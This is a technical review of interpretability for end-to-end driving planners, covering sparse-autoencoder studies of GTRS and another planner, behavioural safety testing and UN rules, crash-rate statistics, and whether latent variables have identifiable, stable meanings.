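Motzkus and Bernhard draw a relevance map for a single feature. The calculation starts from the score of a chosen path and works backwards through the network, dividing the score among the units that contributed to it. At the SAE, it keeps only the share that passed through the feature of interest, then traces that share back to the pixels. The map therefore covers one feature, whereas an ordinary saliency map covers the whole decision. Motzkus and Bernhard warn that the map can mislead, because a feature may represent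 the lighting, the weather or the car's own speed, none of which has a specific location in the image. In GTRS, the convolutional layers also tend to produce high relevance in the centre of the image, whatever the feature.

The last method removes an input and records which features change. Removing iPad's rear camera changed none of them, and Motzkus and Bernhard found no measurable gradient from the planner's output back to that camera. iPad therefore seems to ignore what is behind the car, which is one of the study's clearest findings about a planner rather than an SAE. But the gradient would have shown this without an SAE.

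A feature's label does not show whether the feature counted for or against a decision. In one scene, the model chose a path that went straight on while a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was highly active. The feature indicated that a left turn was possible, and it lowered the score of the chosen path. An engineer who looked only at the most active features could have mistaken it for a reason to go straight.

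All these labels rest on a researcher's judgement. Motzkus and Bernhard accept that many features may have no clear meaning and that a complete dictionary is generally not feasible. They don't report how often two people would give a feature the same label. Tao and colleagues have since described a benchmark, not yet public, that scores features against marked cars, roads and traffic lights.

### From features to scores

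To find out which features affect which head, Motzkus and Bernhard set one feature to its dataset average and measure

effect of feature i on head h = average of |f_h(z) − f_h(z with zᵢ at its average)|,

where f_h(z) is the output of head h. Repeating this for every feature would take too long. They therefore estimate all the effects first, multiplying the gradient of the head's output by the feature's distance from its average, and run the exact test only on the strongest candidates. They then drop every link weaker than a set fraction of the head's strongest one. The links that remain form what researchers call a circuit.

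The circuit for the "car ahead" features connects them to every head in GTRS, including the one for traffic lights. The features' influence on the collision heads is much stronger for paths that would probably hit the car in front, as it should be. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that the link to the traffic-light head comes from a correlation in the training data, where a close vehicle ahead often means that a junction is near. If so, the planner might misjudge a red light when no car is waiting at it.

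The intervention shows that these features influence the traffic-light head, at least with the SAE in place. The explanation also holds only if the label is complete. The researchers computed the circuit from the ten scenes that activate each feature most, and many of those may contain junctions. A feature named "car ahead" could partly stand for the junction, in which case its effect on the traffic-light score would be reasonable. Removing the car from the image but leaving the junction would help separate the two explanations. Because the formula uses absolute values, the circuit also doesn't show whether a car ahead raises or lowers the score.

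GTRS's scoring makes the traffic-light head even harder to interpret. The head gives its highest score when there is no traffic light, because no violation is possible. Attribution methods identify parts of the image that raise an output, but here the output is high because something is missing. Motzkus and Bernhard recommend that future planners predict violations instead, so that a high output corresponds to something visible.

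### Removing three features

Motzkus and Bernhard then used the circuits to change how GTRS drives. Feature 177 had a negative influence on several heads, and features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it. Setting all three to zero in every scene raised the driving score from 0.496 to 0.593, above the 0.524 that GTRS achieves without an SAE.

| Measure | SAE unchanged | Three features removed |
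|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Stays in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Drives in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Keeps a safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Obeys traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The total score can rise while the car makes less progress because of how the benchmark combines its measures. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a formula that multiplies the results for collisions, drivable area, driving direction and traffic lights by a weighted average of the other measures. Progress has a weight of 5/16 in that average, so losing 0.10 of it lowers the average by only about 0.03. A path that leaves the road can lose its whole score. Lane keeping and two measures of comfort make up another 6/16 of the average,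 but the paper reports no figures for them.

The experiment shows that the three features affect which path the planner chooses, but not that they represented a mistake. Motzkus and Bernhard selected the features for their influence on the heads and don't label any of them, so the improvement didn't depend on knowing what the features mean. A simpler explanation is that removing them made the planner more cautious, which the benchmark rewards. The researchers describe the new behaviour as more conservative. Comparing the result with a version of GTRS made to favour slower paths would show whether removing the features does more than make the planner cautious.

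The study also doesn't report a control that removes three random features. This matters more than usual here because replacing the SAE can shift the score by more than the 0.096 gained from the removal. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, ran such a control on models that control robot arms. In OpenVLA, removing single features that changed at key moments of a task lowered the success rate from 68.0% to an average of 48.8%, while removing random active features left it at 68.7%. But in one layer of a second model, removing random features lowered the rate from 96.4% to 73.0%. Without the control, nobody can tell which of these cases GTRS resembles. Tao and colleagues could not find public code or trained SAEs for the GTRS study in November 2026, so outsiders can't easily run the control themselves.

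Jin and colleagues also avoid the problem of reconstruction errors. Instead of passing on the rebuilt activation, they add only the change that the intervention causes:

x′ = x + D(z′ − z),

where z′ is the code after the intervention. If z′ equals z, the model behaves exactly as it did without the SAE. With this method, a study of GTRS could start from 0.524 instead of 0.496, and any change in the score would come from the removed features.

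### Route intent that was already in the input

Gagvani and colleagues analysed a planner they built themselves, so their study is a weaker test of whether the method suits models designed by others. The planner performs comparably to a version of GTRS trained on the same 250,000 Waymo samples. Averaged over the five-second prediction, its chosen paths lie 1.40 m from the human driver's, compared with 1.48 m for GTRS. The planner uses only a front camera and compresses its information into a query of 384 numbers. The query starts with the car's past four seconds of motion and the route intent (straight, left or right), and four processing blocks then add information from the image. The planner uses the final query to propose 50 paths and picks the one with the lowest predicted error.

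The researchers trained an SAE with k = 24 on this final query. They kept the 258 features that were active in 0.5% to 50% of scenes, and linked any two whose on-off patterns had a correlation of at least 0.35. This produced four clusters of 64, 36, 34 and 27 features. One was most active when the car drove straight slowly or stood still, one when it drove straight fast, and the other two in left and right turns. Assigning each scene to its most active cluster recovered the route intent in 98.3% of cases.

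The planner receives that intent as an input, so the clusters show that the final query still carries it after four rounds of processing and that the SAE preserves it. They don't show that the planner inferred from the image where the road leads. The same applies to speed, which the planner can calculate from the past motion it receives.

The 98.3% accuracy also makes the method look better than it is, because most scenes involve driving straight on. Accuracy was 99.8% for those scenes, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns. These average 98.3% only if between 78% and 89% of the scenes are straight, so always guessing "straight" would have been right at least 78% of the time. Weighting the three intents equally gives an average accuracy of 93.0%, which is still high. The grouping looks fairly robust, as a clustering method without a correlation threshold put 94.3% of the features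 in the same groups.

### How much of the code comes from the image

Gagvani and colleagues sought to separate the image's contribution from that of the planner's other inputs, intent and history. They ran each of 9,000 images with all three intents and two standard histories, one stationary and one moving steadily at about 6 metres per second. They then used analysis of variance to divide the variation in the resulting 54,000 codes according to the inputs that produced it.

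| Source of variation in the SAE's code | Share |
|---|---|
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Intent alone | 26.1% |
| Past motion alone | 24.0% |
| Combination of intent and past motion | 16.9% |
| Combinations that include the image | 18.5% |

About two thirds of the variation would therefore remain if every image were identical. Gagvani and colleagues emphasise the other third, which shows that the code does not merely copy the intent and past motion. These proportions depend on the design of the test, which pairs every image with every intent, including left turns where there is no road to the left. On a real drive the intent rarely changes while the image changes constantly, so the image could account for a larger share.

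A small share of the variation can also decide what the car does. When the researchers changed a green light to red in one image, only a few features changed much, but the chosen path switched from driving on to stopping. The percentages describe only the SAE's code, which discards the query vector's length and keeps at most 24 active features. Repeating the analysis on the query's 384 numbers would show whether the percentages also hold for the planner.

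### Editing the image and editing the feature

Gagvani and colleagues tested the features in two further ways. First, they used an image-editing model to change 615 road scenes, for example by turning a green light red or adding a stop sign or a pedestrian. They kept the intent and past motion fixed and recorded which features changed. Second, they raised the activation of one feature at a time and measured how much harder the planner braked.

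If a feature stands for a reason to stop, adding a stop sign should activate it, and raising its activation directly should increase braking. The two effects matched in direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation between their sizes was 0.172, which accounts for only 3% of the variation. A correlation that weak needs about 130 data points to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

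The edits show that the planner reacts to lights and signs, a finding that does not depend on the SAE. The interventions show that many features influence the path. The study does not firmly connect these two results, so an engineer could not use it to say that the car stopped because a certain feature detected the sign. The comparison may understate the features' role, since the researchers raised each feature in the 64 scenes where it was already most active, not in the scenes they had edited. A more direct test would set the features in the original scene to their values in the edited scene and check whether the car then stops.

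In an appendix to the paper, Gagvani and colleagues compared the driving that normally accompanies a feature with the driving that results from raising it, for 270 features. The two agreed in direction for 56.7% of features on braking, and for only 40.3% on the curvature of the path. A label based on the scenes in which a feature is active is therefore a poor guide to what the feature does. For example, feature 137 had the most reliable effect on braking, and raising it increased braking in all 64 scenes. But it belongs to the cluster for fast driving on straight roads, so a researcher who labelled it from its cluster would probably have called it something like "open road".

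### An adapter and its controls

Gagvani and colleagues also used the SAE to improve the planner. They trained a small network, called an adapter, that takes the SAE's code and predicts the error in the planner's score for each path. They then used these predictions to correct the scores. The average error of the chosen path fell by 3.44%, or about 5 cm.

Two controls make this result easier to interpret than the removal of features from GTRS. An adapter that received the raw query instead of the SAE's code reduced the error by 2.74%, and one with a randomly initialised encoder, trained for the task, reduced it by 2.86%. Most of the gain therefore comes from information in the query that the planner's scoring stage had not used. The SAE accounts for the remaining 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, or slightly less than a centimetre. The paper does not report how much results vary across training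 runs, so a difference this small might not appear again if the experiment were repeated. Even if it did, it would not show that people can understand the code, only that another network can use it easily.

### No car on the road

Neither study tested its method in a car on the road. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation is entirely open-loop. Motzkus and Bernhard refer to improved closed-loop behaviour, but they tested GTRS on NAVSIM. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains that this benchmark scores a single four-second plan at a time. The second version of NAVSIM adds a stage that uses synthetic images prepared in advance. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) report that this version's scores agree fairly well with closed-loop simulation (R² = 0.8). However, the planner still never drives long enough for its own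 errors to accumulate.

Reconstruction errors could be serious for a planner that runs with an SAE inside it. Jin and colleagues put SAEs into OpenVLA and let it control a simulated robot arm. At one layer, the SAE explained 99.9% of the variance, but the success rate fell from 68% to zero even though no features had been changed. Small reconstruction errors changed which action the model chose, and the arm typically stopped. The view then stayed the same, so the model had no new input that could make it move the arm again. In the second robot model, SAEs that explained between 96% and 99.7% of the variance left the success rate above 95%. Motzkus and Bernhard report the share of variance explained for GTRS, but these two cases could not have been distinguished by that measure.

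## The case for judging a driving system by its behaviour

On the behavioural view, safety depends on what the car does on the road, so engineers don't need to interpret the driving network. Its supporters think regulators should test a driving system much as an examiner tests a learner driver. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told the US road-safety regulator that any rules for an automated driving system (ADS) should "evaluate the ADS as a driver and hold it to demonstrable, enforceable standards."

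A driving examiner judges how a learner drives, not how the learner's brain recognises a red light. By the same reasoning, an explanation of a driving system's latents is unnecessary, because a car can drive safely even if nobody can explain how. Motzkus and Bernhard themselves raised GTRS's driving score by removing three features they had not labelled. An explanation would also not be enough, because even an engineer who knew exactly which feature responds to red lights would have to count the misses to find out how often it misses one.

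The comparison with a learner is imperfect, though, because a short driving test relies on the examiner's many safe assumptions about people, such as that someone who stops for a pedestrian in a blue coat will also stop for one in a red coat. NVIDIA's networks kept their lane in the simulator by relying on distorted trees and poles, which no examiner would have thought to check. A behavioural assessment of a network therefore has to cover far more situations than a driving test does.

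### Scenarios, safety cases and the UN rules

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. The camera works and the network runs as trained, but the car still interprets the scene wrongly. Engineers list known hazardous scenarios, test the car in them, and search for unknown ones. For a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, they might vary the distance, the car's speed and the lighting, and record when the car fails to stop.

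The ITF, an intergovernmental transport body, warns in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) that such tests give more assurance about common scenarios than rare ones. A fixed list of scenarios also lets manufacturers tune their cars to the test, so the ITF recommends continually updating and randomising them.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, with a third edition in 2023, calls for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. One claim might be that the car gives way at pedestrian crossings. The developer would have to supply test results and argue that the tested crossings represent the ones the car will meet. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers machine learning in road vehicles, including the training data, the testing of the trained model and its monitoring in use. It is a "publicly available specification",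 a step short of a full ISO standard. Both documents are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

The UN rules are meant to become law. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a vehicle-standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. The regulations consist of two parallel texts, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, because countries belong to different vehicle agreements.

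Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News expected it to enter into force in about a month, but the United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The global technical regulation is implemented through national law, and *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US regulator NHTSA, explains that a country may decide it cannot adopt the text. The UN working group is already planning amendments, and its agenda for 7–11 December 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, includes the provisions on safety cases.

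Under these rules, a manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, submit a safety case, and test the car in simulation, on a track and on real roads. The car must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human, and it must carry a data recorder. After release, the manufacturer must monitor and report how the cars perform. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) includes minutes in which Japan's representative explains that the rules depend less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" than on the safety case, the management system and monitoring.

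UN News and NHTSA list these requirements without mentioning any explanation of a network's internal computation. Siddartha Khastgir, a safety engineer quoted in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls the approach "technology neutral", which a rule about latents would not be. Some governments have wanted more openness. In UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the French expert describes transparency as the basis for trust in AI. ITF, which can only advise, recommends designing AI in a way that "explains how specific decisions are made based on specific inputs", so that known risks don't return.

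The value of a safety case also depends on how well it is reviewed. Consumer Reports notes that the US relies mainly on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles, and warns that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It also wants regulators to define how they will measure whether a system is equivalent to a competent and careful driver.

### 275 million miles without a death

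The obvious way to compare a car with human drivers is to drive it a long way and count the crashes. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far it would have to go. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a car has the same rate F, its chance of getting through one mile without a death is R = 1 − F, and its chance of getting through n miles is Rⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below F, a death-free drive of that length must have no more than a 5% chance of happening at rate F. With C for the confidence level,

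Rⁿ = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln R.

Since ln 0.05 is about −3.00 and ln R is about −0.0000000109, n comes to 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. By their formula for drives with failures, one death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes even longer. The relative error of a count of x deaths is roughly 1.96/√x at 95% confidence, so the fleet would need to record (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" and need other methods too.

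The fleet size of 100 cars is arbitrary. In a 2025 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, answered that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a car is safe enough to release, and a developer can't put 100,000 cars on the road to find that out.

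Strigini's own objection is that the calculation ignores everything known about the car before it starts driving. Suppose a new car has a rate of either 0.5 or 5 deaths per 100 million miles, and then drives 10 million miles without one. An assessor who began with a 10% suspicion that it was the dangerous kind should lower that to 7%, and one who began at 50% should lower it to 39%. Both estimates change little, so most of the confidence has to come from evidence gathered beforehand. Interpretability could provide some of that evidence, although simulation, track tests and careful engineering could too.

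### Crash rates of a deployed fleet

The largest published record comes from Waymo, whose robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
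| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The first row corresponds to three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Waymo doesn't compare deaths separately, and it would be too early to do so, because at the 2013 national rate human drivers would have had only about three deaths over that distance.

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that US law requires. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in the last row would be about 74%. Waymo has not adjusted the comparison for time of day, and none of its five cities gets much snow.

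The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) checked Waymo's record by a different method. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes, 159 qualified. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of those in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers' in the same places. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The injury crash rate was 81% lower than for human drivers, close to Waymo's own figure. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

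A difference this large would be hard to explain away, but the comparison is with average drivers, some of them drunk or drowsy. The UN standard is a competent and careful driver. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how far they drive. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. If leaving out such drivers halved the benchmark rate for serious crashes, Waymo's reduction would still be about 90%.

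Even so, Waymo decides whether a car is "safe enough" before release, through its safety case, and uses the crash record only afterwards, to check that decision.

### Networks that also output objects or reasons

Some developers train a network to drive from end to end but also have it produce outputs that people can check, such as boxes around other road users, a map of the lanes, or an occupancy grid, which marks where the space around the car is filled. UniAD, a research planner from 2023, tracks objects, maps the road and predicts occupancy as well as planning a path, and all these parts can be trained together. Waymo says its system passes learned vectors between its parts, along with explicit objects and road elements. Waymo's crash record is therefore weak evidence of how a network without such outputs would drive.

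An engineer can test these outputs much as they would test a module. If the lidar detects something solid 20 metres ahead and the occupancy grid is empty there, the network has made a perception error, which the engineer can find without waiting for a crash. The decoded map of Chen and colleagues worked similarly, though it was meant to explain the latent state.

How much such an output explains depends on where it sits in the network. If the planner receives only the list of objects, it has no information about a cyclist missing from the list. But this design brings back the bottleneck that Bojarski and colleagues objected to, since anything the list has no entry for is lost. If the planner also receives learned vectors, it can use information that appears in none of the checkable outputs. If the boxes come from a side branch, the network may draw a perfect box around a cyclist and still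 choose a path without taking the cyclist into account.

Explanations in words are even easier to read, but harder to trust. Wayve's LINGO-2, a driving model from 2024, comments on its driving while it drives. Such models learn from people's descriptions of traffic, so they learn what a person would probably say in a given scene. When a car slows near a pedestrian, the model is likely to produce "Slowing for the pedestrian", even if the controller was responding to the brake lights of the car in front.

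If a car is said to slow for a pedestrian, researchers can test that reason by editing the pedestrian out of the image and running the network again. If the car slows just as much, the pedestrian was not needed to make it slow. Gagvani and colleagues made such edits to see how their planner's features responded. But the test requires no access to latents, so it should suit people who judge a system by behaviour alone.

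### The next version and the missing cause

Interpretability researchers can reply, as safety engineers do, that a crash record describes software that may no longer be in the car. Koopman (2025) writes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update, like every change in the surroundings where the cars operate, "potentially invalidates previous experience". UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) recommends that an update should not significantly change a certified function without renewed certification. A later UN document, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats any retrained network as a new version that needs validating again, but neither document solves the problem of collecting enough miles with each new version.

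Totals from IIHS and Waymo suggest the fleet averaged about 12 million driverless miles a month between the end of 2024 and June 2026. At that pace, it would need almost two years to drive 275 million miles on one unchanged version. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so testing for them takes fewer miles. By the same formula, about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash would show with 95% confidence that a version's rate of such crashes is below Waymo's human benchmark. The fleet covers that distance in five weeks.

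Rare situations are a bigger problem. Suppose the new version mishandles something that comes up once in 50 million miles. After 14 million miles, there is a 75% chance that no car has met it, so the fault would not appear in the version's record. An engineer who could see from the latents that the controller relies on the wrong thing might catch the fault sooner, but so far neither SAE study of driving planners has found such a fault in a car on the road.

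A system can also make travel safer on average but more dangerous for some group. Koopman mentions this problem, called risk transfer, as well as negligent driving that happens not to cause a crash. Waymo's figures partly address risk transfer, since injury crashes were 93% lower for pedestrians and 86% lower for cyclists. But the figures count only crashes, so they would not reflect a car regularly passing too close to cyclists without touching them.

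Testing or driving can reveal a failure but not its cause. ITU's *Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)* (2023), a presentation at the UN's telecommunications agency, describes a hypothetical crash involving Molly, a girl crossing the road alone. The recorder that the UN rules require could show investigators when the car braked and how fast it was going, but not necessarily whether the network missed her, mistook her for something else, or registered her correctly and chose a bad path.

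The right repair depends on why the system failed. Chen and colleagues examined two simulated collisions that would have looked the same in a crash count, but the decoded maps suggested a different repair for each.

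## Does a latent variable have a fixed meaning?

Testing a car's behaviour doesn't require naming its latent variables, but the other three approaches depend on such names. Hasani linked one interneuron to left turns, Bairouk and colleagues suggested that variable 2 captures critical features such as obstacles, and Motzkus and Bernhard call several features of GTRS "car ahead". If an engineer retrained a controller on the same recordings with a different random seed, the number that sets its starting weights, the new copy could drive just as well while variable 2 tracked the brightness of the sky. The old name would then apply only to the original training run, and the engineer would have to label the variables again after every update.

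A latent variable is identifiable if the data and the training objective determine what it represents. If many assignments of meaning fit equally well, the one a network learns depends on chance. A name could still be accurate for a single network with fixed weights. But each variable may also, by chance, represent a blend of several things, in which case no short name is accurate even for that network.

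### The rotation problem

The prior of a standard VAE treats a code z with n latent variables as n independent draws from a standard normal distribution:

p(z) ∝ exp(−½ (z₁² + z₂² + … + zₙ²)).

This probability depends only on how far the code lies from zero. Multiplying the code by a rotation matrix U gives a new code, z′ = Uz, at the same distance, so the rotated codes follow the same distribution as the originals. If g is the old decoder, a new decoder

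g′(z′) = g(Uᵀz′)

first undoes the rotation and then draws the same picture. The two models produce the same images with the same probabilities, and no amount of camera data can tell them apart. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, prove that every model of this kind with a fixed prior has the same problem, whatever the shape of the prior.

The argument extends to driving if the controller can also undo the rotation. Take a code with two variables, where z₁ is the bend of the road, z₂ is the brightness of the scene, and the steering command is y = 10z₁. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

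z₁′ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and z₂′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

Adding the two shows that z₁ = (z₁′ + z₂′)/√2, so

y = 10(z₁′ + z₂′)/√2 ≈ 7.07z₁′ + 7.07z₂′.

For a frame with z₁ = 0.4 and z₂ = 1, the original controller outputs the command 4. The rotated code is (−0.42, 0.99), and the command is again 4.

| Raising by one unit | Effect on the picture | Effect on steering |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | Road bends by 1 | 10 |
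| z₂ | Scene brightens by 1 | 0 |
| z₁′ | Road bends by 0.71, scene darkens by 0.71 | 7.07 |
| z₂′ | Road bends by 0.71, scene brightens by 0.71 | 7.07 |

The two systems drive identically, and neither steers by brightness. An engineer who perturbed the original code would correctly conclude that brightness doesn't affect steering. In the rotated code, perturbing either variable changes both the brightness and the steering, so the engineer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the car steers by brightness.

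The split of the steering effect between individual variables has no fixed meaning, but the rotation leaves part of the explanation unchanged. Steering depends on a single direction in each code, with a strength of 10, so the squares of the two steering effects add up to 100 in both. An engineer can find that direction from the gradient of the steering command and decode pictures along it. In either system, the pictures will show the road bending at constant brightness.

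### An impossibility theorem and 12,000 models

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove a more general result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A code is disentangled when each factor in the scene, such as brightness, changes only one latent variable. For any prior with two or more independent continuous variables, infinitely many transformations of the code leave its distribution unchanged but make every new variable depend on every old one. For example, uniformly distributed variables can be converted to normal ones, rotated and converted back, whereas rotating them directly would change their distribution. A training method that receives only images therefore can't distinguish the disentangled code from the mixed one.

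The theorem leaves open whether methods succeed in practice, since real scenes may have structure that a suitable method can exploit. Locatello and colleagues therefore trained more than 12,000 models, combining six methods, all variants of the VAE, with six strengths of the extra penalty, seven sets of images and 50 random seeds. The images showed simple objects such as shapes and cars. The researchers knew the true factors behind each image, so they could score how well each code separated them.

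The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in the scores. The method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. In many cases, a run with a poor setting scored higher than a run with a good one because of the seed.

The researchers also looked for a way to pick out the good runs without knowing the true factors. Neither the reconstruction error nor the KL term reliably identified them. Choosing the settings that scored best on one set of images and using them on another did at least as well as a random choice in 59% of trials. Recordings of real roads don't come with the true factors, so an engineer who trains a driving VAE has no dependable way to tell whether a run was good.

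Even when the true factors are known, how disentangled a representation appears depends somewhat on the score used. An extended version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), stresses that the measures do not always agree. Of the six scores that Locatello and colleagues compared, modularity agreed least with the others. It also disagreed with the mutual information gap when Wang, Xiao and colleagues compared small driving controllers.

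### How a standard encoder favours some axes

A standard VAE partly escapes the rotation argument because its encoder gives each latent variable its own σ and adds independent noise to each. Rotating a code whose variables have different σ would make their noise correlated, which such an encoder can't represent. Rolínek and colleagues show with a small example how this makes training prefer some axes to others. Their decoder turns two latent variables, x and y, into three pixel values:

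4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y.

Noise in the code then adds an expected squared error of 50σₓ² + 3σᵧ², where 50 is 4² + 3² + 5² and 3 is 1² + 1² + 1². In effect, the KL term fixes the product σₓσᵧ = c. The smallest possible error is then 2√(50 × 3)c, or 24.5c, which the encoder reaches by giving x much less noise than y. Rotating the code by 45 degrees changes the coefficients to 30.5 and 22.5 and raises the minimum to 52.4c, which pushes training away from the rotated code.

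However, training does not specifically favour axes that mean something to a person. In this example the error is lowest, at 23.2c, when the axes are turned about five degrees from x and y. If x were exactly the bend of the road and y exactly the brightness, each of the turned variables would mix the two slightly. Training favours directions that change the pixels by very different amounts, much as principal component analysis does. If two things change the pixels independently and equally strongly, training does not favour one rotation over another.

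Experiments by Rolínek and colleagues suggest that the effect is real but limited. On a standard set of simple shapes, a VAE with a heavier KL penalty scored 0.33 out of 1 for disentanglement. When they let the encoder represent correlated noise, which restores the freedom to rotate, the score fell to 0.12.

The VAE of Bairouk and colleagues has independent noise across its latent variables, so its axes are not completely arbitrary. The 19-neuron controller, an NCP, should restrict them further. Each of its connections applies its own response curve to one latent variable, and the wiring is sparse, so the controller can't exactly undo an arbitrary rotation of those variables. But the wiring is randomly generated, so the axes that suit it need not correspond to road edges or vehicles, and different wiring could favour different axes.

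### Is a steering label enough?

The impossibility theorem applies to training on images alone, but driving recordings also contain the driver's steering. Khemakhem and colleagues show that such extra information can make a code identifiable. They replace the fixed prior with one that depends on a second observed quantity u, such as a class label or the time. If the latent variables' distributions change with u in enough different ways, and different codes always give different images, the data determine every variable up to its order and scale.

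For n variables whose means and variances both change with u, the theorem requires 2n + 1 suitably different values of u, so VAE-NCP, with 32 variables, would need 65. In a test on artificial data with five variables and 40 values of u, the recovered variables had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones. An ordinary VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover them.

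The driver's steering label helps much less than this result might suggest. In the network of Amini and colleagues, the label fixes the meaning of the steering variable but not of the other 24, which can still mix with each other. In VAE-NCP, the label affects only the controller's output. The two codes in the 45-degree example give the same command for every frame, so their steering loss is also the same.

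Making the prior depend on the steering command wouldn't solve this. Brightness has much the same distribution on bends as on straight roads, so the command doesn't help determine which variable should represent it. Khemakhem and colleagues also prove that if the latent variables are normally distributed and only their means change with the conditioning variable, they can still be rotated. So if a sharper bend only shifted the mean of each variable, the variables' meanings still wouldn't be fixed.

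Driving video does offer richer information. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) shows that the time index or the recent history of a signal can serve as u. A car's log also records speed, and often location, and an engineer could divide a long drive into 65 or more stretches that differ in these respects. But the theory assumes that the true factors vary independently within each stretch, and on real roads a stationary car ahead and a nearby red light tend to occur together.

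### Do sparse features come back?

In principle, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has less freedom to rotate its features. If one active feature describes a scene, the same scene would need two after rotating that feature and another by 45 degrees, and training penalises or forbids the extra active feature. The planner's weights also stay frozen, so if a second SAE trained on the same activations finds different features, a change in the planner can't explain the difference.

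The best evidence on how often this happens comes from language models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in random seed. They then matched the features of each pair using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one pairing. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The two SAEs shared 42% of 32,000 features in a small model, Pythia 160M, and 30% of 131,000 in Llama 3 8B.

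A cosine of 0.7 is far higher than chance would give in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but it allows an angle of almost 46 degrees. The rotated variable in the two-latent example, an equal mixture of road bend and brightness, would just pass.

Features that did not reappear often had convincing descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its closest match in the other SAE had an alignment of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. A researcher who trained only one SAE would have had no reason to doubt either feature.

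Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. They compared only decoder directions, which is a looser test than Paulo and Belrose's. The unstable features mattered less to the model, were active less often, and mostly stood for trivial patterns such as word fragments. In a driving model, rarely active features could include the ones engineers most want to find, such as one for a child running into the road.

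The unstable features did not reappear individually, but together they spanned much the same subspace in every run. This is the rotation problem again, confined to part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced it with artificial data built from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but features for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. More training helped, but about 8% of the GPT-2 features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

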